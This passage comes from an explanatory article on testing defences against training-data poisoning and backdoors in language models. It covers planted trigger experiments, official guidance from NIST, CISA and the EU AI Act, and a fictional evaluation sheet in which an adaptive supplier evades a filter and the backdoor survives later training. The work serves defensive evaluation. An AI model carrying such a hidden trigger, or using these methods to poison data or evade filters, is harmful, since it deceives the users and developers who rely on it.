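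Suppose a developer invents 12 triggers, each of which should make the model add a particular harmless phrase to its answer. The developer writes 50 documents for each of the first three triggers, 250 for each of the next three, 1,000 for each of the next three and 5,000 for each of the last three, 18,900 in all, and mixes them into the raw web text before filtering. The developer also tests the model on 100 triggers that appear nowhere in the data, to measure how often it adds a phrase by chance. This gives a baseline without pre-training a second model.

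For each trigger, the developer then records how many documents the filters kept, and the ASR after pre-training and after the last stage. If the filters keep all 250 documents for three of the triggers and none of those backdoors works at the end, but all three with 1,000 documents do, the figure of 250 overstates the danger to this pipeline for this behaviour. If the filters keep only 25 of the 250, the failure doesn't show whether the figure is an overstatement, because the model was trained on far fewer poisoned documents than the experiment used.

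The check has weaknesses. Twelve backdoors in one model might interfere with each other, and a phrase at the end of an answer may be easier to plant than a harmful action. The documents could also contain signs of how they were made that real poison lacks. A developer might be reluctant to publish the results. Even so, the check would measure persistence at a scale academic researchers can't afford.

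### What official texts ask for

NIST last updated its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, in 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its poisoning categories include attacks that lower general performance, targeted attacks and backdoors. It also describes defences and their limits. Developers can use it as a shared vocabulary to describe a threat model, but they can't pass or fail it because it sets no requirements.

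In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies issued guidance on AI data security. ExecutiveGov reports that the guidance advises organisations to verify where data came from when they collect it and to carry out quality controls. Benchmarks don't score these kinds of safeguards. The guidance sets no minimum recall or maximum attack success rate.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data. The article also requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't specify a poisoning test or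 a passing score. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

More specific tests could come from technical standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting standards to support the Act. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it meets the matching requirement. A poisoning test in such a standard would have far more influence than any research benchmark. It would also give attackers a fixed target, so the standard would need an adaptive test or regularly changed attacks.

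A good score on an industry safety benchmark doesn't show that a model has no backdoor. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons first released in 2024, grades a chatbot's responses to hazardous prompts. A backdoored model could get a good grade if none of the prompts contains the trigger.

### A reporting sheet for one evaluation

In the following fictional evaluation, a company fine-tunes a customer-service assistant on examples bought from outside suppliers and wants to know how well a filter protects the assistant. The evaluators plant a backdoor that makes the assistant add a set phrase to its answers. The same sheet could go into a system card, the document many developers publish with a new model.

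| Item | What the evaluators report | Claim it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A supplier can add examples to the fine-tuning data. It can't change other data or the training recipe, and doesn't know about the filter. | The result covers suppliers. It doesn't cover pre-training text or a corrupt employee. |
| Budget | 100 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones, or 0.5% of the data, with one pass through the data. | The result holds for about 100 examples. A supplier who can plant 500 needs a new test. |
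| Controls | The ASR is 0.4% for a matched clean control and 88% with the poison and no filter. It is 87% after deleting 694 items at random. | The poison causes the behaviour, and shrinking the dataset doesn't remove it. |
| Trials | Five poisoned datasets with two seeds each, so ten models per condition. After filtering, the ASR averages 6%, with a highest value of 31%. | The filter usually stops this attack, but it can leave a partial backdoor. |
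| Operating point | The evaluators set the threshold beforehand on separate clean data. The filter removes 94 poisoned examples and 600 clean ones. | Recall is 94% at a 3% false-positive rate for this attack. |
| Adaptive test | An attacker who knows the filter makes 40 attempts. For the best one, recall falls to 61% and the ASR after retraining is 72%. | A supplier who knows the filter can reach at least 72%. |
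| Later training | Clean preference training on 5,000 pairs lowers the 72% to 58%. | This later stage doesn't remove the backdoor. |

The random-deletion control deletes 694 items because the filter removes that many, 94 poisoned and 600 clean. Only 14% of the removed items are poisoned, so a flag is weak evidence against a supplier.

One run, at 31%, raises the average to 6%. The other nine models average about 3%. With one partial backdoor in ten runs, the true share of runs that would produce one could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the evaluators can't tell the company whether the 31% was a rare accident.

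The 72% is the best of 40 results, so luck may have raised it, and the later fall to 58% could be chance if it comes from a single model. The sheet should therefore record whether the evaluators reran the best attack with new seeds and how many models they tested.

The evaluators can therefore tell the company that the filter cut one backdoor's success rate from 88% to 6% when the supplier didn't know about the filter, but that a supplier who did know reached 72%. They can't say that the pipeline is protected. The company would need separate evidence that every supplier's file goes through the filter, and a test of the pre-trained model it started from, which could already contain a backdoor.
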